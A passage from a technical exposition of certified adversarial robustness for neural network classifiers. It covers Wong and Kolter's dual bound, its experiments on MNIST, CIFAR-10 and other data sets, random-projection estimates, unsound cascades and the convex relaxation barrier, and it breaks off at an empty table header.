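for the smallest entry of J. Any ε with J_ε ≥ 0 is a valid answer, even if the iteration has not converged. In the network bounded by hand earlier, with s = z_p + z_q, centre (0, 0) and a margin of 1 − s, all the limits scale with ε. The fixed-slope bound on the margin is 1 − 3ε, which certifies a radius of 1/3. The true minimum is 1 − 2ε, so the decision boundary is actually 1/2 away.

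### The 2018 experiments

Wong and Kolter began with a two-dimensional problem that they could plot. They placed 12 points at random in the unit square, at least 0.16 apart in ℓ∞ distance, and gave them random labels. With ε = 0.08, the squares around the points do not overlap, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. Standard training classified the points correctly but left adversarial examples inside some of the squares. Training on the robust loss produced a network that was certified robust at all 12 points.

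For MNIST, Wong and Kolter used a convolutional network with layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units. They trained it for 100 passes over the data with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, in batches of 50 images. They also trained networks on three other data sets. Fashion-MNIST has small pictures of clothing in place of digits, HAR has smartphone sensor readings of people walking, sitting and so on, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers. The HAR network had a single hidden layer of 500 units, and the networks for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN were convolutional.

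| Data set | ε | Training | Test error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust loss | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | robust loss | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
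| SVHN | 0.01 | standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust loss | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

Two of the error rates are slightly uncertain, but not by enough to change the overall conclusions. For SVHN, the certified error is 40.67% in the paper's table but 42.09% in its text. For MNIST, the paper reports a test error of 1.80%, but Tjeng and colleagues measured 1.89% on the released network.

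The MNIST result was a large advance at the time. The first version of the paper, from November 2017, had reported a certified error of 8.4% on the same task. The same architecture, again trained on the exact bound, later reached 4.48%, according to Wong and colleagues. Training against the bound raised the ordinary test error by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but by much more on Fashion-MNIST, where it more than doubled. On SVHN, the guarantee covers only very small perturbations, up to about two and a half of the 255 brightness levels, and about two fifths of the images still have no certificate.

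The true worst-case error lies between the PGD error and the certified error. For the robustly trained networks, these two differ by 0.4 percentage points on HAR, 1.7 on MNIST, 2.9 on Fashion-MNIST and 6.9 on SVHN. For the standard MNIST network, the bound certifies none of the images, although PGD found no adversarial example for 18% of them.

Training on MNIST took about five hours on one Titan X graphics card, with 120,000 steps of roughly 0.15 seconds each. Every step recomputes ℓ and u for all 50 images in the batch.

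With some random initial weights, the optimiser got stuck when ε was 0.1 from the start. All of those runs converged when Wong and Kolter started at 0.05 and raised ε in equal steps to 0.1 over the first 50 passes. For SVHN they raised it from 0.001 to 0.01 in the same way. The optimiser probably got stuck because a network can lower its robust loss by ignoring the input. If all ten logits are equal everywhere, every J_t is zero and the robust loss is log 10, or about 2.3. A randomly initialised network with many unstable units can start with a much higher loss, which is easy to reduce by shrinking all the weights. A smaller ε keeps the early bounds tight enough for the network to learn something about the images first.

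### Sparse filters

After training, the filters in both convolutional layers of the MNIST network were highly sparse, and some were all zeros. Wong and Kolter attribute this to the term −ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ in J.

A linear classifier shows how such a term produces exact zeros. Let there be two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and let the score be θᵀx + β. The worst-case margin over the ball is

```
y(θᵀx + β) − ε‖θ‖₁,
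```

so every non-zero weight θ_j costs ε|θ_j| on every example. At the optimum of a smooth convex loss, θ_j is exactly zero whenever the averages of feature j over the two classes differ by less than 2ε. (Examples on which the loss is steeper count for more in these averages.) The adversary can shift the feature by ε in each class and so close any gap smaller than 2ε, which makes the feature useless to the classifier. An ordinary loss would still use it.

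In a network with one hidden layer, the penalty is the ℓ1 norm of a product of both layers' weights and the slopes between them. Wong and colleagues say that it regularises the network with strength ε. They consider their networks over-regularised, with so many zero filters and weights that much of the networks' capacity is unused.

This complicates Wong and Kolter's explanation for the weaker results. On Fashion-MNIST they saw no overfitting and suspected that the network was too small. On SVHN, the certified error at ε = 0.01 fell while the training ε was rising towards that value and then stopped improving, so they concluded that a larger model was needed. But a network with unused filters already has spare capacity, and the robust loss discourages using it. More units might help, as they did in some later experiments on larger networks, but size is unlikely to be the only constraint.

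### Stable units

Training also visibly changes the activation bounds, leaving few units of the MNIST network unstable. In the first hidden layer, more than half of the units were always inactive for a typical image. In the second layer, more units were always active than always inactive.

Tjeng and colleagues counted the units in four networks of this architecture, each trained with Wong and Kolter's method for a different ε and examined at that ε. The counts are averages per test image, out of 4,804 hidden units.

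| ε | Unstable | Always active | Always inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 1,553 | 3,130 |
| 0.2 | 116 | 3,203 | 1,486 |
| 0.3 | 151 | 3,991 | 662 |
| 0.4 | 173 | 4,353 | 279 |

Making the ball four times as wide adds only about 40% more unstable units, because training compensates for the wider ball. At ε = 0.4 the network keeps 91% of its units active throughout the ball, so it behaves almost like a linear function around each image. It can still use different linear functions around different images, but the stability raises the test error from 1.89% at ε = 0.1 to 26.13% at ε = 0.4.

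Tjeng and colleagues also varied the size of the ball for the network trained at ε = 0.1. The number of unstable units rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. They saw no such threshold in a network trained against PGD or in one trained against Raghunathan and colleagues' bound. Adversarial training also produced many stable units, so robustness itself seems to increase their number. The sharp threshold suggests that training on the linear bound has a more specific effect, keeping units just stable enough for the chosen ε.

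Training a network against the bound makes the bound tight. Wong and Kolter found that the gap between the bound and the linear program's exact optimum was very small after robust training and much larger for random or normally trained networks. On HAR, they trained the 500-unit network at five values of ε and compared the certified error with the error under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single gradient step.

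| ε | Certified error | FGSM error | Difference in points | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.80% | 22.20% | 0.60 | 9.20% |
| 0.1 | 37.09% | 36.62% | 0.47 | 15.74% |
| 0.25 | 64.47% | 64.24% | 0.23 | 47.66% |
| 0.5 | 67.86% | 67.32% | 0.54 | 47.08% |
| 1 | 81.80% | 81.80% | 0.00 | 81.80% |

(The first row differs slightly from the main HAR result.) At every ε, the bound overstates the worst-case error by at most 0.6 percentage points. On random networks the bound loosened quickly as ε grew, but here it stays tight because each network has adapted to its own ε. A tight bound does not mean that a network is useful. A network that gives every input the same answer is useless, yet it is perfectly robust and easy to verify, and its three errors would coincide as they do in the last row.

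### The semidefinite alternative

Raghunathan and colleagues had released a different trainable bound a few days before Wong and Kolter's first version appeared. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and starts from the gradient. Let f be a rival's logit minus the true one. Over the ball, f can rise by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient, and for such a network the gradient has the form

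```
∇f = W_1ᵀ diag(v) s,
```

where v contains the output weights for this pair of classes and each entry of s is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Raghunathan and colleagues let every entry of s take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the input. Finding the largest norm is then still a hard quadratic problem, so they relax it to a semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues. The program does not involve the image, so one solution per pair of classes covers the whole data set. Its dual is again a source of valid bounds at every training step, and evaluating it mainly requires the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

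Raghunathan and colleagues' network with 500 hidden units had a certified error of 35% on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same architecture on their own bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues evaluated both networks with both bounds.

| Network trained on | PGD error | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
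| Linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound gave almost no guarantee on the network trained for the other, although both networks resisted PGD fairly well. The network trained with the linear bound had the better guarantee but did worse against PGD. Raghunathan and colleagues called the two approaches comparable but complementary. The linear method had a practical advantage because it already worked for deeper networks, including the convolutional one with a certified error of 5.82%.

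Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, later explained part of this result. On a typical input, about 20% of the hidden units could switch between active and inactive in the network trained on the linear bound, compared with 75% in the network trained on the semidefinite bound. The linear relaxation is loose at these units because each one needs a triangle. The older semidefinite bound treats every unit as able to switch on any image, so it gains nothing from stable units.

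The same paper introduced a stronger semidefinite program that works at any depth. It uses the ReLU identity z(z − ẑ) = 0 and handles all the units jointly. On 1,000 random test images, it gave a certified error of 20% for both networks. The linear program gave 22% for the network trained on the linear bound and 97% for the other. For a four-layer network trained only against PGD, the semidefinite program gave 18%, while the linear program certified no image. Here both programs used activation bounds from interval propagation, which may have particularly disadvantaged the linear program.

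Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the gain with the same two hidden units as in the network bounded by hand, which receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The true maximum of z_p + z_q is 2, and the linear program gives 3. The semidefinite program replaces each variable by a vector, whose component along a fixed unit vector e stands for the variable's value. The condition z(z − ẑ) = 0 then limits the component of z to half the sum of ẑ's component and ẑ's length. Adding the two units gives

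```
z_p + z_q  ≤  x₁·e + ½( ‖x₁ + x₂‖ + ‖x₁ − x₂‖ )  ≤  1 + √2  ≈  2.41.
```

The last step holds because x₁ and x₂ have length at most 1, so the squares of the two lengths in brackets sum to at most 4. The two ReLU inputs therefore cannot both reach their maximum length, a restriction that separate triangles cannot represent.

The stronger program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the linear program. The stronger program would have bounded 12 images in the five hours that Wong and Kolter needed to train on MNIST.

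## Residual networks and random projections

Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has 4,804 hidden units in a single chain of layers. Image classifiers were already much larger in 2018, and many were residual networks (ResNets), in which some layers also pass their output to layers further ahead. Wong and colleagues adapted the method to such networks later that year. They built the dual network from separate pieces, one for each operation, and during training they replaced the two sums in J that took the most computation with random estimates. They also chained several robust networks into one classifier. This gave their lowest error figures, but others later showed that it did not provide a valid guarantee.

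### Dual layers

The terms of J come from conjugate functions, f\*(y) = max_v (yᵀv − f(v)), which Wong and Kolter had already used for the triangle relaxation. If f is 0 inside the ball around x and infinite outside it, f\*(ν) is the largest value of νᵀv on the ball, which is xᵀν + ε‖ν‖₁. These are the two input terms of J with their signs reversed. The other terms come from similar calculations for the network's layers.

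Wong and colleagues write a network as a list of vectors:

```
z_i = Σ_{j<i} f_ij(z_j)      for i = 2, …, k.
```

Here z_1 is the input, z_k holds the logits, and f_ij is the function layer i applies to the output of layer j. A linear map and the ReLU after it count as two layers, so this notation does not need hats to mark pre-activation values. In a simple chain, layer i takes input only from layer i−1, but a skip connection also gives it the output of an earlier layer.

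As before, each equation gets a vector of multipliers ν_i. One vector z_i can now appear in several equations, so Wong and colleagues collect the terms by vector and not by equation. They also keep two copies of the input, one confined to the ball and one free, and ν_1 is the multiplier for the equation between them. With ν_k = −c and any values for the other multipliers, this gives

```
cᵀz_k  ≥  −xᵀν_1 − ε‖ν_1‖₁ − Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} H_i,

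H_i = max over z_i of ( −ν_iᵀz_i + Σ_{j>i} ν_jᵀ f_ji(z_i) ).
```

Each H_i is a conjugate that involves only one vector and the operations that take it as input. A dual layer consists of a rule for computing ν_i from the later multipliers and an upper bound on H_i when ν_i follows that rule. Any upper bound on H_i gives a valid bound on the verification problem, and a closer one makes that bound tighter.

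For a linear layer y = Wz + b, the quantity to maximise is (Wᵀν_y − ν_z)ᵀz + ν_yᵀb. It has no upper limit unless ν_z = Wᵀν_y, in which case it equals ν_yᵀb. The dual layer is therefore multiplication by Wᵀ, and it adds no looseness to the bound.

A ReLU unit y = max{z, 0} has the same factors as before, so ν_z is 0 if the unit is always inactive, ν_y if it is always active, and uν_y/(u−ℓ) if it is unstable. The upper limit is 0 for a stable unit, and the triangle gives −ℓ[ν_z]₊ for an unstable one. For a simple chain, these dual layers reproduce J with the fixed slope.

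### Skip connections run backwards

A typical residual block computes y = z + W_b max{W_a z + b_a, 0} + b_b. The vector z is used twice, once by the layer W_a and once by the final addition. Write ν_a for the multipliers of W_a z + b_a. Then H for z is finite only if

```
ν_z = W_aᵀν_a + ν_y.
```

The first term passes through the block's layers. The second comes directly from the end of the block, so the dual network has the same skip connection in the opposite direction. Gradients follow the same two paths in backpropagation.

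Adding the two paths lets them cancel, as a small example shows. Let s range over [−1, 1] and let the block compute y = s + max{−s, 0}. This equals max{s, 0}, so its true range is [0, 1]. The ReLU has ℓ = −1 and u = 1, which makes the fixed slope 1/2, and the lower limit comes from the pass

```
ν_y = −1
skip connection:   −1
through the ReLU:  (−1) · 1/2 · (−1) = 1/2
ν_1 = −1 + 1/2 = −1/2

J = −|−1/2| = −1/2.
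```

The upper limit is exactly 1, so the dual network's range is [−1/2, 1]. Interval propagation adds the ranges [−1, 1] and [0, 1] as if they were independent and gets [−1, 2].

Other operations need their own dual layers. Wong and colleagues derive one for hardtanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. When the input can fall below −1 or rise above 1, the upper line has slope 2/(1−ℓ) and the lower line has slope 2/(1+u). This dual layer is linear only if the slopes are equal, which requires u = −ℓ.

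Batch normalisation rescales each unit by its mean and variance over a batch of images. In training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch, which the theory doesn't cover. Wong and colleagues still use the batch's own statistics in training, as a heuristic. At test time the mean μ and variance σ² are fixed, so the operation is affine and its dual layer is exact.

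They found that batch normalisation can help training converge but makes the bound worse, because it centres the pre-activations near zero, where ReLUs are hardest to bound. For example, a unit whose range over the ball is [1, 3] is always active and needs no triangle. If the batch mean is 2, subtracting it moves the range to [−1, 1]. The unit is now unstable, and its triangle is the largest possible for that width because zero is in the middle of the interval.

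Each dual layer depends only on its own operation, so Wong and colleagues' AutoDual procedure can assemble the dual of a whole network automatically, much as automatic differentiation assembles gradients. Like Wong and Kolter's algorithm for a chain, AutoDual works forward from the input and builds each ReLU's dual layer once it has ℓ and u. It computes activation bounds only for operations that require them. When computing J requires only a product such as νᵀb, AutoDual passes the single vector b through the network instead of an identity matrix.

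### Estimating a norm from random numbers

AutoDual alone doesn't make the bound practical for large networks. The exact bound still has quadratic complexity because P and Q have many rows. The bound uses those rows only to compute ‖ν̂_1‖₁ and the sums Σℓ[ν]₊, and Wong and colleagues estimate both from far fewer random rows.

The estimate uses the standard Cauchy distribution, which has density 1/(π(1+r²)). The density is bell-shaped, but extreme values are so common that the distribution has no mean. If R_1, …, R_n are independent standard Cauchy variables, then the weighted sum a_1R_1 + … + a_nR_n has the same distribution as ‖a‖₁ times a single standard Cauchy variable, where ‖a‖₁ = |a_1| + … + |a_n|. Li, Hastie and Church derive this in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l_1* from the characteristic function, which is the average of exp(itR). For one standard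 Cauchy variable, it is exp(−|t|). Because the variables are independent, the characteristic functions of the terms multiply, which gives exp(−‖a‖₁|t|) for the sum.

A standard Cauchy variable lies between −1 and 1 with probability 1/2. The median of |aᵀR| is therefore ‖a‖₁, and the median of several independent draws estimates it. For a = (3, −4), each draw is 3R_1 − 4R_2, and half of all draws have an absolute value below 7. If five draws have absolute values of 3.6, 4.2, 6.7, 9.5 and 47.7, their median is 6.7, close to the true norm, but the 47.7 raises their mean to 14.3. Taking more draws would not make the mean a reliable estimate, because its expected value is infinite.

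With r draws, the median has a relative standard error of about π/(2√r), according to Li and colleagues. That is roughly 50% for 10 draws, 22% for 50 and 16% for 100. With few draws, the median is also too high on average, by about 12% for 11 draws and 2.5% for 51, by their formula.

If the adversary moves within a Euclidean ball, J contains the Euclidean norm instead. Wong and colleagues then use normally distributed random numbers, because 3R_1 − 4R_2 has standard deviation 5, the Euclidean norm of (3, −4), when R_1 and R_2 are independent standard normal variables.

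### The sum over unstable units

The sum Σℓ[ν]₊ is not a norm, but a norm is the only difficult part of it. Since [ν]₊ = (ν + |ν|)/2 and ℓ is negative at every unstable unit,

```
Σ ℓ[ν]₊ = ½ ( Σ ℓν − Σ |ℓν| ),
```

where all sums run over the unstable units. Let w be the vector with entry ℓ at each unstable unit and 0 at each stable one. Then

```
Σ ℓ[ν]₊  ≈  ½ ( νᵀw − median |νᵀ diag(w) R| ).
```

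The first term is exact and requires passing only one vector, w, through the network. The second term uses r random vectors, with each entry scaled by ℓ or set to zero.

Wong and colleagues derive this version in their appendix, but the formula in their main text, which also appears in the conference proceedings, doesn't match it. The main-text formula sets the weight to 0 at unstable units and u/(u−ℓ) at stable ones, so it omits the units that should contribute to the sum and gives the others the wrong weight. Suppose two unstable units have ℓ = −2 and −1 and ν = 1/2 and −3, and an always-active unit has bounds 1 and 3 and ν = 5. The true sum is −2 · 1/2 = −1. The appendix version gives ½(2 − 4) = −1 if the norm is exact. The main-text version gives 0, which would make the bound too high by 1.

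### Why the cost becomes linear

The matrix P is the product W_1ᵀD_2W_2ᵀ⋯, and the estimate needs only RP, where R has r rows of Cauchy random numbers. We can compute RP without forming P by multiplying R by W_1ᵀ first, then multiplying the r resulting rows by each remaining factor in turn. The same works for each hidden layer, which contributes r random rows and one exact row. One more row carries the input x.

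For the small MNIST network with r = 50, this takes 204 rows, compared with up to 5,588 in the exact computation. The number of rows no longer depends on layer width, so for convolutional networks the work grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. Each hidden layer still adds 51 rows. The reduction is smaller for a network with few unstable units. The exact computation needs about 900 rows for one robust MNIST network, in which Tjeng and colleagues counted 121 unstable units.

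Random projection works only if the dual network is linear, which it is with the fixed slope. CROWN's slopes, for instance, depend on the sign of ν̂ for each objective, and a random mixture of rows does not preserve those signs.

The backward pass in training also uses less memory, because the gradient flows only through the entries that attain the median. For a single convolutional layer, Wong and colleagues found that the time grew by about 0.23 microseconds per hidden unit. At 4.2 million units, about 80 times the size at which the exact method had run out of memory, the estimate took 0.96 seconds for ten images.

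### From an estimate to a certificate

The median estimate can't certify robustness, because in about half of all draws it is smaller than the true norm, which makes the estimated J higher than the valid bound. The same error can make activation bounds too narrow, so that an unstable unit is treated as stable and not given the triangle relaxation. The estimate can still be used in training, because the loss only has to give a useful direction for updating the weights.

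For testing, Wong and colleagues propose computing the bound exactly. This needs less memory than exact training because the program stores nothing for gradients. They describe all their reported certified errors as upper bounds on the error under any attack, which would not be true of median estimates.

If the exact computation is still too large, an estimator that uses the geometric mean of the absolute values instead of the median gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The logarithm of a standard Cauchy variable's absolute value has mean zero and finite variance, so averaging the logarithms works even though averaging the values does not. Li and colleagues derived explicit error bounds, which show that if the geometric mean is divided by 1−t, for some t between 0 and 1, the probability that the result is below the true norm falls exponentially in r.

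A certificate needs every estimate to be high enough at the same time. In the small MNIST network, each unit of the first hidden layer needs one estimate, each unit of the second needs two and each unit of the third needs three, so the number of estimates is

```
N = 3,136 + 2 · 1,568 + 3 · 100 = 6,572.
```

For a total failure probability of δ = 0.01, each estimate may fail with probability at most 0.01/6,572, or about 1.5 in a million. Wong and colleagues meet this limit by taking the largest of ten independent geometric means. The largest is too low only if all ten are, so each may fail with probability 0.26, and r = 200 with t = 0.22 is enough.

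The 1% is the chance that the random projections make at least one estimate too low. If all the estimates are high enough, the certificate covers every attack in the ball. But each estimate is 28% higher than the plain geometric mean, and taking the largest of ten raises it further, so the bound is looser than the exact one. Ten estimators with 200 projections each also need 2,000 random vectors for the input alone, while the exact computation needs only 784, one per pixel. The approach could therefore save computation only for much larger inputs or layers.

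### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues tested three architectures. The small network is Wong and Kolter's, with two convolutional layers. The large one has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units. The ResNet has four residual blocks. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They trained all the networks below with 50 projections, except the one marked "exact".

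| Data set | Network | ε | Test error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small, exact | 0.1 | 1.26% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | small | 0.1 | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST | large | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | small | 0.3 | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| MNIST | large | 0.3 | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | small | 2/255 | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | large | 2/255 | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 2/255 | 31.72% | 46.11% |
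| CIFAR-10 | small | 8/255 | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | large | 8/255 | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 8/255 | 71.33% | 78.22% |

Training with projections raised the small MNIST network's certified error by half a percentage point. Even 10 projections gave a test error comparable to exact training, although each estimate had a large error. Wong and colleagues suggest that the noise also reduces overfitting, since it narrowed the gap between certified error on the training and test images. With 10 projections, one pass over the training data took less than a minute and used less than 700 megabytes of memory on a single graphics card.

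On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's certified error for perturbations of up to 2/255 was 46.11%, far below the previous best of 80%. At 8/255, the size that most attack studies consider, its certified error was 78.22%, and it misclassified 71% of the images without any attack. Adversarial training had an error of 53% against the best attacks at that size, which is only a lower bound on its worst-case error but is well below the ResNet's error on unperturbed images.

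Larger networks didn't always help. The CIFAR-10 ResNet took 28 minutes per pass, compared with 8 for the large network, and lowered the certified error at ε = 2/255 by only half a percentage point. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.3 on MNIST, the large network had a higher certified error than the small one. In a separate MNIST experiment at ε = 0.1, making the layers eight times as wide reduced the certified error from 6.51% to 4.79%. Doubling the width again raised it to 5.27%, which Wong and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

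### Cascades

The robust loss drives many weights to zero, so Wong and colleagues' networks left much of their capacity unused. They tried to get around this with a cascade, a sequence of networks in which the first trains on all the images and each later one trains only on those that the earlier ones cannot certify. A new image goes through the networks in order until one can certify its own answer, and the cascade returns that answer. If none can, it returns the last network's answer without a certificate.

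On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the cascade of ResNets reduced the reported certified error from 46.11% to 36.41% but raised the ordinary test error from 31.72% to 35.93%. For small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, the certified error fell from 4.99% to 3.13%, while the test error rose from 1.37% to 3.13%. Wong and colleagues expected this, because a cascade brings the two errors closer together. Once a network certifies a wrong answer, no later network can correct it. At 8/255, the test error was already above 70% and fell slightly.

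However, the cascades' certified errors are not valid. Mangal, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) that a cascade can certify an image and still give a different answer elsewhere in the ball. Each network's own certificate is sound, but a small perturbation can change which network decides.

An example with two classifiers of a single number s and ε = 1 shows this. The first classifier answers A below −1/2 and B above it. The second always answers A. At s = 0, the decision boundary is 1/2 away, so the first classifier cannot certify its answer, and the second certifies A. At s = 1, the boundary is 3/2 away, so the first classifier certifies B. The cascade therefore certifies different answers for two inputs that are ε apart.

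Mangal and colleagues built an attack based on this principle and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. The attack looks for a perturbation that prevents the earlier networks from certifying their answers or causes a network with a different answer to certify it. The table gives some of their measurements.

| Networks in the cascade | ε | Claimed certified error | Error under the attack | Certified error of the best single network |
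|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, exact | 0.1 | 3.67% | 88.83% | 4.46% |
| MNIST small | 0.3 | 34.59% | 92.33% | 43.79% |
| CIFAR-10 small | 2/255 | 43.35% | 49.87% | 53.57% |
| CIFAR-10 large | 2/255 | 35.13% | 41.85% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10 small | 8/255 | 71.68% | 76.21% | 79.42% |

In every row, the attack produces more errors than the certificate allows. On MNIST, the first cascade is much less robust than one of its members. Mangal and colleagues write that this is "almost always" true, but their data show it for only seven of the fifteen cascades, all on MNIST. For the CIFAR-10 cascades, the attack error is below the single network's certified error, so either the cascade or the single network could be more robust. Mangal and colleagues did not test the ResNet cascade with the 36.41% figure because only one of its networks was available.

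The single-network results still hold, and Mangal and colleagues' measurements of certified error agree with Wong and colleagues' to within one percentage point for eight of the nine ℓ∞ networks that both report. Mangal and colleagues also propose a weighted vote as a sound way to combine networks. The ensemble certifies an answer only if the certified votes for it outweigh all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any rival, so that it would still win if every uncertified network changed its vote. They found it difficult to improve on a single network this way on realistic data, because the networks must be robust on different images yet overlap enough to form majorities.

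### Alternatives to the projections

Training with a linear-time bound can still be slow. In *MixTrain*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) timed Wong and colleagues' training with 50 projections on the large CIFAR-10 network at 2.16 seconds per batch of 50 images, about 180 times the 0.012 seconds for ordinary training. Wong and colleagues' figures imply about 0.47 seconds per batch for a network of the same size, so the true factor may be closer to 40.

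MixTrain instead saves computation by computing a sound bound for only a few randomly chosen images in each batch, sometimes just one out of 50. It uses the ordinary loss for the whole batch. The bound uses parallel lines, as in Fast-Lin, and no random estimates. A weight α balances the two losses. It rises by 0.05 after each pass if the network's accuracy is above a target and falls by 0.05 otherwise.

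Wang and colleagues gave both methods 12 hours of training on one graphics card. The CIFAR-10 networks had to withstand perturbations of about 2/255. The ImageNet-200 network, trained on small photographs in 200 classes, had to withstand perturbations of 0.007.

| Network | Method | Seconds per batch | Test error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 large | projections | 2.157 | 38.1% | 50.6% |
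| CIFAR-10 large | MixTrain | 0.268 | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | projections | 1.914 | 41.9% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | MixTrain | 0.281 | 28.7% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet-200 ResNet | projections | 3.392 | 85.6% | 94.9% |
| ImageNet-200 ResNet | MixTrain | 0.396 | 73.8% | 80.6% |

A fixed time limit favours the faster method, and at least part of MixTrain's lower test error comes from including the ordinary loss, which is independent of how one computes the bound. Random projections still gave a lower certified error on the large MNIST network at ε = 0.1, 3.6% against 4.8%. MixTrain's sampling works with any bound, so it can also be combined with random projections.

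In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) shrink the matrices without random numbers by using hybrid zonotopes, a variant of the sets that DeepZ tracks. In DeepZ, each pixel and each unstable unit has its own noise variable, which corresponds to one row of P or Q. A hybrid zonotope keeps a limited number of these variables and adds the absolute values of the remaining coefficients to a separate error interval for each unit. This loses some of the dependence between units but, unlike the median estimate, gives a valid bound at every training step. Mirman and colleagues used this method to train ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer residual network, and the deeper DenseNet-100.

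Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, improved on the 2018 CIFAR-10 results with convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT). At 2/255, their network had a certified error of 39.5% and a test error of 21.6%, compared with 46.11% and 31.72% for the ResNet that Wong and colleagues trained with projections.

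## How loose the bound is compared with the exact linear program

The certified error includes some robust images that the bound is too loose to certify. Comparing the fixed-slope bound with slower, tighter methods shows how many such images there are and which part of the calculation makes the bound loose.

### Three sources of loss

Part of the gap comes from the fixed slope u/(u−ℓ), which is usually not the best choice for given ℓ and u. Solving the final linear program exactly removes this loss. The activation bounds widen the gap further because Algorithm 1 computes ℓ and u with the same fixed slopes, layer after layer, and each loose bound enlarges a triangle used in later steps. Removing this loss as well requires solving two linear programs for every hidden unit. Any remaining gap comes from the triangles themselves.

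For a single margin, the resulting bounds are ordered:

```
fixed-slope bound  ≤  LP for the margin only  ≤  exact LP bound  ≤  true minimum
```

"LP for the margin only" means solving the final program exactly but keeping Algorithm 1's ℓ and u. By weak duality, the resulting bound is at least as high as the fixed-slope bound. The exact LP bound is at least as high as the margin-only bound because it uses tighter activation bounds, which put each triangle inside the one it replaces. In the earlier hand-worked example, the fixed slopes lowered the lower limit on s from 0 to −1, while the triangles raised the upper limit from 2 to 3.

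### The convex relaxation barrier

The fixed-slope bound comes from a dual problem. Salman and colleagues proved two theorems showing that, for a large class of methods, a better dual cannot beat the exact LP bound.

Salman and colleagues first prove strong duality, which means that the best dual solution attains the optimum of the relaxed problem exactly. For ReLU networks this is a standard fact about linear programs. The theorem extends it to activation functions with curved bounds, such as tanh, as long as the slopes of those bounds stay finite. The usual proof of strong duality requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and a network may not have one. Suppose a unit has zero weights and a bias of −1, but is given the loose bounds ℓ = −1 and u = 1. Then ẑ is always −1, where the triangle has zero height, so the lower and upper limits on z are equal. Salman and colleagues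 avoid needing a strictly feasible point by showing that small changes to the constraints change the optimum by at most a proportional amount.

The second theorem concerns an approach that other researchers had proposed in 2018. It forms the Lagrangian of the original, non-convex problem, with a multiplier for each equation z = max{ẑ, 0}, instead of first relaxing each ReLU to a triangle. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound. The best such bound equals the one from the triangle relaxation, even though the Lagrangian uses the exact ReLU.

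The reason is visible at a single unit. Once the multipliers are fixed, the minimisation splits into separate problems, and each unit contributes

```
minimum of  aẑ + bz   over   ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u,  z = max{ẑ, 0}
```

for some numbers a and b. This is a linear function minimised over the graph of the ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, and the convex hull of this graph is the triangle. Replacing the graph by the triangle therefore changes nothing, whatever the multipliers are. In the two-unit network with margin m + z_a − z_b, the dual of the original problem also stops at m − 1/2, although the true minimum is m.

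Salman and colleagues call the exact LP bound a convex relaxation barrier. No method that relaxes each activation function separately over an interval can give a tighter bound, and this includes the fixed-slope bound, DeepZ, CROWN and interval propagation. Optimising the slopes, even separately for every hidden unit, can at best approach the barrier. This limit assumes that the activation bounds ℓ and u come from the same class of methods. If an exact solver supplies tighter ones, the LP bound built from them can be tighter too.

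### Certified error on MNIST

Salman and colleagues computed the exact LP bound for a range of networks to measure the gap between the barrier and the true value, which the theorems don't give. The linear programs within one layer are independent, so a cluster of 1,000 machines could solve them in parallel. The study took about 100 million jobs and more than 22 CPU-years.

To measure certified error, they used two small MNIST architectures. MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 units, and MLP-B has two hidden layers of 100 units each. They trained some networks normally, some on PGD attacks and some on Wong and Kolter's bound ("dual-trained" in the table). They tested each robustly trained network at the ε used in its training, so each of those rows in the table is a different network. They also ran the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a one-hour limit. It finished on the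 dual-trained networks but sometimes ran out of time on the others, which leaves a range for the true error.

The last column, calculated from the others, shows what fraction of the gap between the fixed-slope result and the true error the exact LP closes.

| Network | ε | PGD error | True error (mixed-integer) | Exact LP | Fixed-slope | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
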